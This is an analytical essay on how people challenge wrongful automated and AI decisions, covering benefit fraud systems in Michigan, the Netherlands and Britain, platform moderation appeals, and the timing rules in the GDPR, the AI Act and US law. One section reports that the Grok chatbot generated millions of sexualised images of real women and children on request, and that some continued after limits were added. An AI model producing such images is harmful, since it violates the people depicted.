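Michigan's unemployment agency started using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared claimants' records with their employers' and could issue fraud accusations without any human review. The agency sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and the program could count a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state took their wages or tax refunds. The agency later reviewed 22,427 decisions the program had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong.

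Most of the delay in Michigan came before anyone sued. If the accusations were spread evenly over the 22 months, about 34,000 of the roughly 40,000 people had been accused by the time of the federal lawsuit in April 2015. The agency ended fully automated fraud decisions less than four months later. People who never saw the accusation could not appeal in time, so individual appeals were a poor way to detect the errors. The state then fought claims for compensation for years, until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people could sue the state for damages.

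Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly told parents to repay childcare benefits. It used a risk model trained on past cases to choose which claims officials should examine. Pi and colleagues note that the model counted foreign or dual nationality as a risk factor. Where officials relied on the model's score, these were AI decisions. But the model doesn't account for the whole scandal, because other families came under suspicion when officials investigated childcare agencies.

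Dutch officials often reclaimed a full year's childcare benefits over a small mistake, such as a missing payment by the parent. Parents who appealed usually lost, because until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted that the law required full repayment. Appeals couldn't reveal this misreading of the law while the judges shared it, and a low overturn rate would have suggested that the tax authority was nearly always right. An audit confirmed discrimination by the authority in 2019, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

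### Britain's Child Benefit suspensions

The most recent of the four cases moved much faster. People who leave the United Kingdom usually lose Child Benefit, and HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, used Home Office flight records to look for them. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that HMRC knew the records could be misleading, because they included trips that were booked but later cancelled and missed the return journeys of people who flew out and came home by train or ferry.

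In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for evidence that claimants still worked in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC then stopped payments to 3,656 people and asked them to prove that they lived in the country. It found 61% of them ineligible, a higher rate than in its other checks, but about 1,400 eligible people also temporarily lost their payments.

When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, the experienced staff weren't available, so it used temporary staff. It decided that the payroll check was too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process. This is a clear case of what Susser calls displacement, because eligible people now had to correct an error that HMRC could have caught before it stopped their money. Anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The flight data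 also covered five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the expansion had begun.

HMRC says that staff, not software, made each decision to suspend payments. But they made them very quickly. New enquiries rose from 268 in the week of 8 September to 5,240 in the week of 20 October, and by the end of October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 people. HMRC's chief executive told Parliament that about 14,400 of the 23,700 people whose cases had closed by late July were eligible (Marks, 2026). In Northern Ireland, where people can fly out and return across the land border from Ireland, 744 out of 826 were eligible.

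#### The warning in the phone calls

Calls from affected claimants rose from 403 in the week of 22 September to 1,131 the week after. HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, and stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month. Stopping on 6 October would have avoided about 14,200 suspensions. Roughly 8,600 of these affected eligible people, assuming the same error rate as for suspensions overall.

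Calls per open enquiry rose from 8% to 13% in a single week, a warning that is easier to see in hindsight. HMRC expected more calls as it opened more enquiries, and complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not increase. Total complaints were a poorer measure, because 6.9 million families receive the benefit and a few thousand people in trouble would barely affect the total.

No single senior official was responsible for the scheme. Staff had made the changes at a workshop, and the board that approved HMRC's use of the flight data didn't know about them. Caputo proposes that an agency should need new approval when an update to an AI system effectively changes the rule. HMRC's experience suggests that a similar requirement would be useful for simpler automation and the human checks around it.

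#### How HMRC cleared the backlog

At the end of October, 20,800 enquiries were still open. HMRC brought back a simpler payroll check, restarted some payments automatically and let people confirm by phone that they were eligible. In November it closed about 8,800 cases, 8,300 of them involving eligible people. It closed only about 2,000 more in December.

HMRC seems to have dealt with the easy cases first, so the error rate looked different from month to month. At the end of December, 93% of the people whose cases had closed were eligible, compared with 61% in July. HMRC also ends payments to people who don't reply, so the 9,300 people it counts as ineligible may include some who were entitled to the money but missed the letter or gave up.

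HMRC couldn't tell the auditors how long eligible people had waited for their payments to restart. Based on its weekly and monthly counts, the average was roughly seven weeks. Child Benefit averages about £37 a week per family, so a typical eligible family went without about £260, and all eligible families together went without about £3.7 million. HMRC later repaid this money. It estimates that the exercise saved taxpayers £60 million, far more than eligible families temporarily lost. But that saving didn't help a family that couldn't pay a bill in October, and by April 2026 HMRC had paid compensation to only 51 people, an average of £63 each.

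HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, at first with no more than 50 new cases a week. It now does the payroll check first and gives people a month to prove they are eligible before it stops their payments. An extra month of payments to all 9,300 ineligible people would have cost about £1.5 million, some of which HMRC could have recovered. By late July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed only about 650, so it has a queue again. The wait does less damage this time, at least in the first month, because payments continue.

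### What people win when they challenge a system

Pi and colleagues studied 43 public disputes over AI and simpler algorithms and recorded their outcomes. One dispute can have several outcomes, so the same dispute can be counted more than once.

| Outcome | Disputes |
|---|---|
| The organisation abandoned the system or plan | 16 |
| Wider changes to policy, law or the organisation | 15 |
| People got compensation or had their earlier position restored | 7 |
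| The organisation repaired the system | 5 |
| A symbolic response or none | 6 |
| At least partly unresolved | 16 |

Only four of the 16 withdrawals came with compensation or restoration. Some of the others had no victims to repay, such as Apple's plan to scan users' photos for child abuse images, which it cancelled before launch. Even so, stopping a system doesn't guarantee that the people it harmed will be repaid. These disputes attracted publicity or reached a court or regulator, so organisations probably abandon systems less often when only a few people complain.

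An organisation can settle individual cases while keeping the system that produced them, as Arkansas did. In 2016 the state began using a scoring tool, simpler than modern AI, to set disabled people's hours of care at home, and nearly half of them had their hours cut sharply. Officials made exceptions for people who sued and restored some benefits, but resisted an audit or a change to the tool. They replaced it in 2019, after a court had ruled against it. A 2023 settlement required the state to pay damages and explain future cuts in detail.

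An exception can be the best result for the person who gets it, since she needs care now and a ruling that covers everyone might take years. But it removes the plaintiff with the strongest reason to keep fighting. UnitedHealth's patients similarly allege that the company paid the few claims that came close to a final ruling.

The fastest reversals came where many people saw the harm at once and the organisation had an easy alternative. In August 2020 an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of British A-level grades from what teachers had given. The students all got their results on the same day, and the government restored the teachers' grades within days. By contrast, Robodebt's letters went out over several years to people who mostly didn't know one another, and abandoning the scheme meant giving up a large expected saving.

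Missouri published a new algorithm for deciding who qualified for care under Medicaid and asked for comments before using it. Legal aid groups and a formal audit found systematic mistakes before they could harm anyone, so the state delayed the launch. Some people still lost benefits after the state switched in October 2024, but the losses have been less severe than early projections.

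## Posts, accounts and fake intimate images: harm done within hours

Online platforms sometimes remove posts that break no rule and leave up posts that do. A wrongful removal harms the person who posted, while a failure to remove usually harms someone else, such as a woman whose face appears in a fake nude photo. Platforms moderate posts with AI classifiers, simpler filters that look for known images or words, and human reviewers, and figures on appeals usually combine decisions made by all three.

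Both mistakes do most of their harm early, because most posts get most of their views soon after they appear. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) used Twitter view counts to estimate that the median tweet gets half of its views within about 80 minutes, and that about 95% of tweets get hardly any views after 24 hours.

Suppose half of a post's remaining views arrive every 80 minutes. If the post announces tomorrow's protest and a filter wrongly removes it after 20 minutes, it has had only 16% of the views it would have had, and restoring it three days later is useless because the protest is over. If the post is a fake nude and the platform removes it after three hours, it has already had 79% of those views, and anyone who saw it could have saved a copy. Late removal still helps the woman in the picture, because an employer might otherwise find it years later by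 searching for her name. The 80-minute figure wouldn't apply to a YouTube video that collects views for months.

Continuing benefit payments during an appeal protects the claimant at the agency's expense. Leaving a disputed post up protects the person who posted it but not the person it harms, and taking it down does the reverse. No single rule for the waiting period can therefore protect people both from harmful posts being left up and from harmless posts being taken down.

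### A suspended account in the European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, lets users complain to a platform that has suspended their account. The platform has to review its decision promptly and can't leave the review to software alone. The user can also sue or, as the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains, go to an out-of-court settlement body, an independent organisation that checks platforms' decisions.

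Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a user in Romania whose account TikTok suspended for supposed hate speech. The user took the case to the Centre, one of these settlement bodies, in March 2025. TikTok sent the post in May, so the user waited between one and three months before the reviewers could see it. The reviewers found that the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. They recommended that TikTok restore it and cancel the penalty on the account, and TikTok did so.

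By March 2026 the Centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts but had reviewed fewer than 150 of them, because platforms rarely sent it the relevant content. When a platform sends nothing for 30 days, the Centre can issue a "default decision" in the user's favour. This counts as a win, but nobody has examined the suspension and the decision isn't binding, so the account may well stay closed.

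Courts can give binding rulings, but they are slow. Danny Mekić, a Dutch user of the social network X, sued after X made his account harder to find in October 2023. An Amsterdam court ruled in his favour about nine months later, in July 2024. His account stayed open, so he lost less than someone who runs a shop through Instagram and loses the whole account.

Publicity can speed up a correction. In mid-2025, many Instagram and Facebook users complained that automated systems had wrongly banned them, some for supposed child sexual exploitation. The BBC reported that Meta, which owns both platforms, restored several accounts after journalists asked about them. Meta denied that there was a wider problem with account bans, and the complaints don't show how many bans were mistakes.

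### What the reversal rates measure

Users in the EU have contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own appeals, and platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, about 30%, according to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). Rates vary by platform. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, reports that it approved 42% of users' appeals in the second half of 2025, or 47% excluding duplicates.

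| Decisions contested | Decided by | Cases reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds, EU | The platforms | 165 million | About 30% |
| All kinds, Tumblr | Tumblr | 7,423 | 47% |
| Removed posts | Appeals Centre Europe | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Posts left up | Appeals Centre Europe | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended accounts | Appeals Centre Europe | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

As with insurance, these aren't error rates. Campaign groups sent the Centre many of the disputes over posts left up, and they probably chose clear violations. The Centre's overturn rate is 59% for the cases that reviewers examined, but 88% if we add the 7,378 default decisions, in which the platform sent nothing.

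Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to reach a decision. The law allows up to 90 days for ordinary cases, as the Centre noted in its first report. According to the European Parliament question *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, proceedings have often run past 90 or even 180 days. With delays this long, a removed post about an election would usually be restored after the vote.

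Even then, the platform may ignore the ruling. In March 2026 an organisation that supports independent media complained about a TikTok video in which someone had used AI to make a real newsreader appear to read a false script about Russian missiles. The Centre ruled that the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April. In more than 1,000 cases from three campaign groups, the Centre disagreed with the platform 68% of the time, but it knew of only a handful in which the platform had complied.

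Meta funds an independent panel, the Oversight Board, and has agreed to follow its rulings on individual posts. But the Board chooses which cases to hear. In 2023 it received almost 400,000 appeals and decided just over 50 cases. Standard cases can take 90 days, and urgent ones up to 30.

One of the Board's first urgent rulings concerned a video of the aftermath of a strike at or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Meta's automated systems removed the video from Instagram in November 2023 and then rejected the user's appeal without human review. Meta restored it, with a warning screen, after the Board took the case. The Board ruled on 19 December, 12 days after announcing its review. This was fast for an appeal, but the user had posted the video about five weeks earlier, which is a long delay for news from a war.

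### The Grok images

Grok is an AI chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's company, and X users can give it instructions in public posts. In December 2025 xAI let them use it to edit photos. Before that, someone who wanted to spread a fake nude had to find a tool, upload a photo, generate the image in private and then publish it elsewhere. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that X combined these steps into one. A user could reply to a woman's photo with a request, and the altered picture appeared in the same thread, so nobody had a chance to stop it between its creation and its publication.

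| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | Users flood Grok with requests to undress women and children in photos |
| By 3 January 2026 | A post from Grok's account admits "lapses in safeguards" |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, gives X until 9 January to explain itself |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia become the first countries to block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
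| 14 January | X announces new limits on editing photos of real people; California opens an investigation |
| Late January | The European Commission opens an investigation under the DSA |
| 14 October | Ofcom begins deciding whether X broke the law |
| 3 December | The Commission's investigation is still open |

On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported the admission. X first responded to the press with "legacy media lies", according to the Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026). The limits of 14 January came at least 11 days after the admission. DW reports that X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in clothing such as bikinis.

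The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, 23,000 of them of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The CCDH based its estimate on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that time. If Grok made the sexualised images at a steady rate, switching the feature off on 3 January would have prevented about 1.6 million of them by 8 January.

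The CCDH's definition included people in underwear or swimwear, so not all 3 million images were fake nudes (The Daily Aus, *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*). *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives a lower figure of at least 1.8 million, which counts only images of women. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (AI Forensics, 2026), an earlier analysis of more than 20,000 images, found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. The totals are uncertain, but even 1.8 million images are far too many for a system that acts only after a victim complains.

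X's changes did not end the problem. Fontana and colleagues collected public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March and analysed 50,041 in which it produced an image. In 1,526 of them (3%), a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok made it. In 57 of these, the user presented themselves as the person in the photo and so may have consented.

The CCDH's figures imply that about 65% of Grok's images were sexualised in early January, but the fall to 3% doesn't measure how well X's changes worked, because Fontana and colleagues counted only cases where the user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person, whereas the CCDH counted any sexualised image of a person. Fontana and colleagues also couldn't retrieve the images from another 1,436 conversations, some of which X may have removed.

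Nine users accounted for a fifth of the 1,526 cases, so suspending people after their first such request could have prevented many later ones, although those users might have opened new accounts.

Reuters reported that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the person hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The European investigation has no outcome yet. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that the law should have helped prevent the episode, because it requires X to assess the risks of its services in advance. None of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok.

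The investigations may still have had an early effect. X announced its limits two days after Ofcom opened its case, and on the same day California opened its own. But X was also facing a public outcry and bans abroad, so we can't tell how much the regulators contributed.

### The 48-hour rule in the United States

Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms in the United States to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, whether the image is real or made with AI. They also have to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. What counts as "reasonable" is unclear, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces these duties and has warned companies that they may have to pay $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026).

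The 48 hours start with the request. If someone posts a fake nude on Friday evening and the woman finds it and reports it on Monday evening, the platform can leave it up until Wednesday evening, five days after it appeared. By then, an ordinary post has had nearly all of its views. If the platform misses the deadline, she can report the platform to the FTC (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026), but that adds another wait.

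Still, a legal deadline could be a large improvement. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes an experiment in which Qiwei Li and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nudes of fictional people on X before the new duty began. They reported 25 under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright violations. X removed all the images reported for copyright within 25 hours, and none of the others in three weeks. The sample is small, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. Li concludes that X responds to legal pressure rather than to its own policies.

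Evidence on compliance with the new law is thin. The FTC has sent letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes, warning that they appear to be breaking the law, but Orrick notes that the agency made no formal finding. Indicator reports that victims may also struggle to find the right form, because adverts for paid removal services can push it down the search results. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* called on companies to publish figures on removals under the law. Response times would be especially useful, since a platform complies whether it takes two hours or 47.

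According to Fontana and colleagues, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) found that a new American regulation had not reduced activity on three forums where people make fake intimate images. The paper came out before the 48-hour duty began, so it doesn't test the deadline. But it is a reason to doubt that the threat of punishment alone will stop people from making new images.

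### Do short deadlines cause wrongful removals?

Critics of the Take It Down Act object that it gives platforms a strong reason to remove lawful posts. According to National Law Review, the law protects a platform that removes a post on request, even if the post turns out to be lawful. If wrongly removing a post costs the platform $50 in lost business, and wrongly leaving one up costs it $53,088, the platform saves money on average by removing any post with more than about a 0.1% chance of breaking the law. The FTC won't punish every failure to remove an unlawful post, but even if it punished only one in 100, the threshold would be about 9%.

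There is some evidence that removal systems make this kind of mistake. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) found that nearly 30% of the copyright requests it studied were of questionable validity. In Li's experiment, X accepted all 25 copyright claims, though they may have been weak because American law generally doesn't give copyright to images made entirely by AI. Li also warns that a law requiring fast removals could cause collateral damage.

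Platforms also remove lawful nudity when no 48-hour deadline applies. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 48% of the removals for adult nudity or sexual activity that it reviewed. Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude, although the photo followed Meta's rules. The photographer complained to the Appeals Centre in December 2025, and Meta restored the photo in March 2026. This evidence doesn't show how many extra mistakes a deadline causes. Measuring that would require comparing similar requests from before and after the law took effect.

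For most intimate images, the quick deadline seems worth some mistakes. A photographer who loses a picture for a week usually suffers much less than a woman whose fake nude stays up for a week. The danger is greater if people use false requests to remove news or political posts. Under American copyright law, people can object when a platform removes their post, and the platform generally has to restore it within 10 to 14 working days unless the other side sues. The Take It Down Act has no such procedure, and even 10 working days would be too long for a post about next week's election.

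## What the law requires, and who bears the loss in the meantime

A law on challenging decisions has to settle how soon someone must answer a challenge, whether the decision takes effect in the meantime, and what happens if the answer is late. A quick answer may be enough for a person with savings, but whether payments continue during the wait matters more to someone who has none. The US Supreme Court considered this in two public benefits cases in the 1970s, long before agencies used AI to decide who gets benefits.

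### Hearings before and after the money stops

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City had ended John Kelly's welfare payments and offered a full hearing only afterwards, with back pay for people who won. The US Supreme Court ruled that the hearing had to come first, because someone wrongly cut off loses "the very means by which to live while he waits". According to Bellovin's summary in *Contestability*, recipients had to be able to speak, see the evidence and question witnesses, because the Court thought most of them couldn't write a suitable legal submission or pay someone to do it. Taxpayers bore the loss in the meantime, since the city had to keep paying people who turned out to be ineligible and would seldom recover the money.

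Six years later the Court let a different agency stop paying before holding a hearing. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Social Security Administration had concluded that George Eldridge was no longer disabled. He could see the evidence and reply in writing before his benefits stopped, but he could get a hearing only afterwards. The Court thought this was enough, partly because disability benefits, unlike welfare, don't depend on being poor, so it expected the typical claimant to cope better without them or to be able to claim welfare. The agency's decision also rested mainly on doctors' reports, and the Court thought a hearing would add less there than in a dispute about whether a witness was telling the truth.

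The Court knew that more than a year could pass between the last payment and a decision after a hearing. Justice William Brennan wrote in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and had to sleep in one bed. Back pay would have come too late to prevent these hardships.

In 1983 Congress gave many disability claimants more protection than the Court had. People whose benefits stop because the agency thinks their health has improved can ask, within 10 days, to keep their payments until an administrative law judge has ruled. They can then pay the rent while they wait, but the agency can ask for the money back if they lose.

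The constitutional right to due process limits governments, not private companies, so *Goldberg* doesn't help someone whose bank or landlord relied on a faulty score.

### Testing an automated system against *Mathews*

*Mathews* gave courts a general test for how much procedure a government owes someone before it takes something away. They weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and how far an extra step would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of that step. The Court didn't turn this into a formula, but a simple version makes the trade-off clearer. An extra check before payments stop is worth its cost when

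e × r × H > C + (1 − e) × B

Here e is the share of decisions that are wrong, r is the share of mistakes the check would catch, and H is the harm an eligible person suffers by waiting without money for an ordinary appeal. C is the cost of checking one case, and B is what the government pays an ineligible person during the check and never recovers.

Suppose a fraud model flags people who receive $800 a month. A caseworker could check each case before the payments stop, which would take a month, cost $100 and catch 80% of the mistakes. Whether the check is worthwhile depends mostly on how often the model is wrong. The two sides in *Mathews* argued over reversal rates ranging from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those appealed after an internal review. In Michigan, the agency found that 93% of the MiDAS program's unreviewed fraud decisions were wrong.

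| Share of decisions that are wrong | Cost of the check for each eligible person it protects |
|---|---|
| 3.3% | About $33,100 |
| 58.6% | About $920 |
| 93% | About $210 |

An eligible person who waits four months for an appeal goes without $3,200 and may lose her home. Most people would put that harm, H, well above $920, but few would put it as high as $33,100. So a government has a weak case for stopping payments first if its system is often wrong and its appeals are slow. If it could decide appeals and repay people within a week, H would be small and stopping first would be much easier to defend.

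The error rate, e, may be unknown. Neither of the figures in *Mathews* was an error rate, and the Court remarked that bare statistics rarely show whether a procedure is fair. An agency can cite its low overall reversal rate, while a claimant's lawyer will cite the high rate among appeals.

One part of *Mathews* may help people who challenge decisions made by software. The Court said that procedure should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". An agency can call one caseworker's unusual mistake an exception, but not a mistake that a program repeats in thousands of files. In *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), which Bellovin also describes, a federal appeals court held that Michigan had denied due process to Walter Barry and others. The state had refused them assistance because a database, which was not AI, wrongly listed outstanding warrants for their arrest.

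A hearing also does little good if the reviewer may consider only what the software considered. Lawfare recommends letting claimants present relevant facts that the automated process left out, for example where the legal standard is "medical necessity". This would raise r in the formula.

### How eight rules answer the same questions

Newer laws deal with automated decisions more directly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights when software alone makes an important decision about them, and Britain has its own version. The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers. In the United States, a White House memo sets rules for federal agencies, Colorado has a law on automated decisions, and Medicare sets time limits for its private insurers, whether or not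 they use AI.

| Rule | How soon must someone answer? | Does the decision take effect meanwhile? | What if the answer is late? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | One month, or up to three in complex cases | Yes | The person can complain to a regulator or sue | Applies since 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 85: complaint to a regulator | No time limit | Yes | No specific consequence | Applies since August 2026 |
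| AI Act, Article 86: explanation | No time limit | Yes | No specific consequence | Formally applies since August 2026, but depends on rules that start in December 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive | Two weeks | Yes | Depends on national law | Countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt it |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | No specific limit for the human review; 30 days to acknowledge a complaint | Yes | The person can complain to the regulator or sue | Main rules in force since February 2026, complaints rule since June |
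| US federal memo M-25-21 | "Timely", with no number of days | Yes, unless another law prevents it | The agency should stop using a system that breaks the rules | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | 30 days for a notice; no limit for the review | Yes | The attorney general can act, usually after a 60-day warning | Covers decisions from 1 January 2027 |
| Medicare Advantage | 7 days for a request and 30 for an appeal; 72 hours for either if urgent | Usually, with an exception for hospital discharges | A late decision counts as a refusal; a late appeal goes to an outside reviewer | New limit for requests since January 2026 |

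None of these laws generally suspends a decision while someone reviews it. A person who loses a benefit, a job or an account normally bears the loss until she wins, even if she has a legal right to human review.

The GDPR comes closest to an exception. If someone disputes the accuracy of her data, she can make the company stop using them while it checks. That could prevent a second wrong decision but won't reopen an account the company has already closed. Half a year could also pass before anyone rules on her case, because the company can take three months over a complex request and, if she then complains to the regulator, the regulator has another three months to tell her how the complaint is going.

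Article 22 also applies only when software alone makes the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. But the article doesn't apply if an employee really considers the case, even though the employee could still be wrong. Britain now lets companies make most important decisions entirely by software, as long as they tell the person affected and let her respond, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

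The Platform Work Directive is faster and more specific. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If she asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it, or compensate her if it can't. But it doesn't have to let her work while she waits, so a courier who earns €100 a day could lose €1,400 before getting a reply. She also generally can't use these rights against a private company until her country has put the directive into its own law.

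American federal agencies have even more freedom over timing. Under the memo, they should provide timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate" for high-impact uses of AI. The 2024 guidance it replaced, quoted by Bellovin, also called for "timely human consideration" without setting a number of days. Caputo notes that the current memo directs agencies to speed up their use of AI. A memo to agencies doesn't normally give individuals a right to sue, so someone whose review takes a year would usually have to rely on the Constitution or the law governing the particular benefit.

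### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful (European Commission, *Article 86*). It does not give them a right to have the decision reversed. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. An explanation can do that only if it arrives before the deadline for an appeal, but Article 86 sets no time limit for providing one.

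Under Article 85, anyone who thinks a company or agency has broken the Act can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. According to *Article 85*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, the authority takes complaints "into account" when it supervises the market. It doesn't have to rule on the person's own case. The European Commission's *Recital 170* page explains that the Act leaves individual remedies to existing EU and national law. This is a reasonable way to avoid creating a second appeals system, but it doesn't make a slow benefits tribunal any faster.

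It is also unclear how much anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for areas such as credit, jobs and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. It didn't postpone Articles 85 and 86, but it did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so a company could argue that it has nothing to explain before December 2027. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped decide their case was postponed to the same date, and people who don't know about the system are unlikely to ask for an explanation.

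The Act will cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the new dates only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that keeps using the same credit model could therefore avoid these duties after 2027, although the GDPR would still apply. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A family that loses its benefits in 2028 because of an old model might have no right to an explanation under the AI Act, even though that right will formally have existed for two years.

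The EU delayed because technical standards were late and many countries hadn't set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Starting on time might have produced a lot of paperwork and little protection. But the delay leaves the people affected by these systems to bear the losses from the missing standards.

The amendments try to prevent one kind of harm before there is a decision to contest. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that create realistic intimate images of people without their consent, including general tools if this is a foreseeable result and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. In the United States, by contrast, the 48-hour deadline for removing an image starts only after someone has published it and the victim has found it.

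### Colorado's new law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that materially influences important decisions in areas including jobs, housing, loans, education and public benefits. Someone who gets an unfavourable decision must receive a plain description of the technology's role within 30 days. They can then correct wrong data and ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to change the decision and doesn't simply defer to the software.

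This is a good definition of human review. However, a company has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and has no deadline for completing it. Suppose a landlord's screening software confuses an applicant with someone who has been evicted. The landlord refuses her on 1 March and sends the notice on 31 March. By then, someone else has probably rented the flat, so even a perfect review in April wouldn't get it for her.

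She can't sue under the new law either, though she keeps any rights she has under other laws. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and he or she usually has to give the company 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the law's first year, assuming it would require 0.4 of a full-time employee. That won't pay for many investigations of individual refusals.

The law also has large exceptions. It excludes most decisions by health insurers, content moderation, and some fraud-prevention technology, so it might not cover a fraud model that stops someone's benefits. A lawsuit by xAI, the maker of Grok, could delay the law's starting date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (May 2026). The attorney general has until 1 January to adopt detailed rules, which could clarify the vague standard for human review.

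### Who pays when the answer is late

A deadline does more good if the organisation loses something by missing it. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to decide ordinary requests for care other than drugs within seven days instead of 14. The median ordinary request already took about a day in 2025, so the new limit mainly helps patients whose insurers are unusually slow. If an insurer misses the deadline, the patient can treat the silence as a refusal and appeal, but the treatment is not approved automatically.

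Medicare has better rules for some patients who have already been admitted. If a hospital patient thinks she is being discharged too soon and asks for an outside review by the day of discharge, she pays no more than her usual share of the costs until noon on the day after the ruling. In a nursing facility, coverage normally ends on the date in the insurer's notice, even if the reviewer hasn't ruled. But if the insurer delays the review by not sending the records, and the reviewer finds that coverage should have continued, the insurer has to pay for the extra days.

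Two older American laws on consumer credit go further. Under one, a credit bureau has to delete a disputed entry if it can't verify it, usually within 30 days. Under the other, someone who disputes a charge on a credit card bill can withhold that amount while the card company investigates, for at most 90 days. Meanwhile, the company can't try to collect the money or report it as overdue. If it breaks the rules, it forfeits up to $50 of the charge, even if the bill was right. Both laws apply whether a person, a simple program or AI made the mistake.

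Interim protection is easy to provide in a credit card dispute, because the customer already has the money and the sum is usually small enough for the company to collect later. A person who is refused a loan or a job has nothing to keep while she waits, and suspending the refusal wouldn't give her either one. To protect a loan applicant, a law would have to make the bank lend to her before anyone had decided whether she qualified, and if she didn't, the bank might never get the money back. A quick review is therefore more realistic for applicants than interim protection.

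### Reports to regulators

Some of the shortest deadlines in AI law concern reports to regulators. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 if someone has died. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives a limit of two days for widespread infringements and for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. A breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as discrimination by a benefits system, can also be a serious incident. Like the right to an explanation, these duties formally began in August 2026 but depend on the postponed definition of a high-risk system.

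In the invented case, a fraud model confused the benefit claimant with someone else, and she didn't receive four payments. Suppose her case counts as a serious incident, and the software's maker learns of it on day 75, when she wins her appeal. The maker has until day 90 to report it, and the authority has until day 97 to act. Her next payment still arrives on day 120, because the authority supervises the software and has no role in paying her. Nobody has to tell her about the report, though it might have helped her prove her case.

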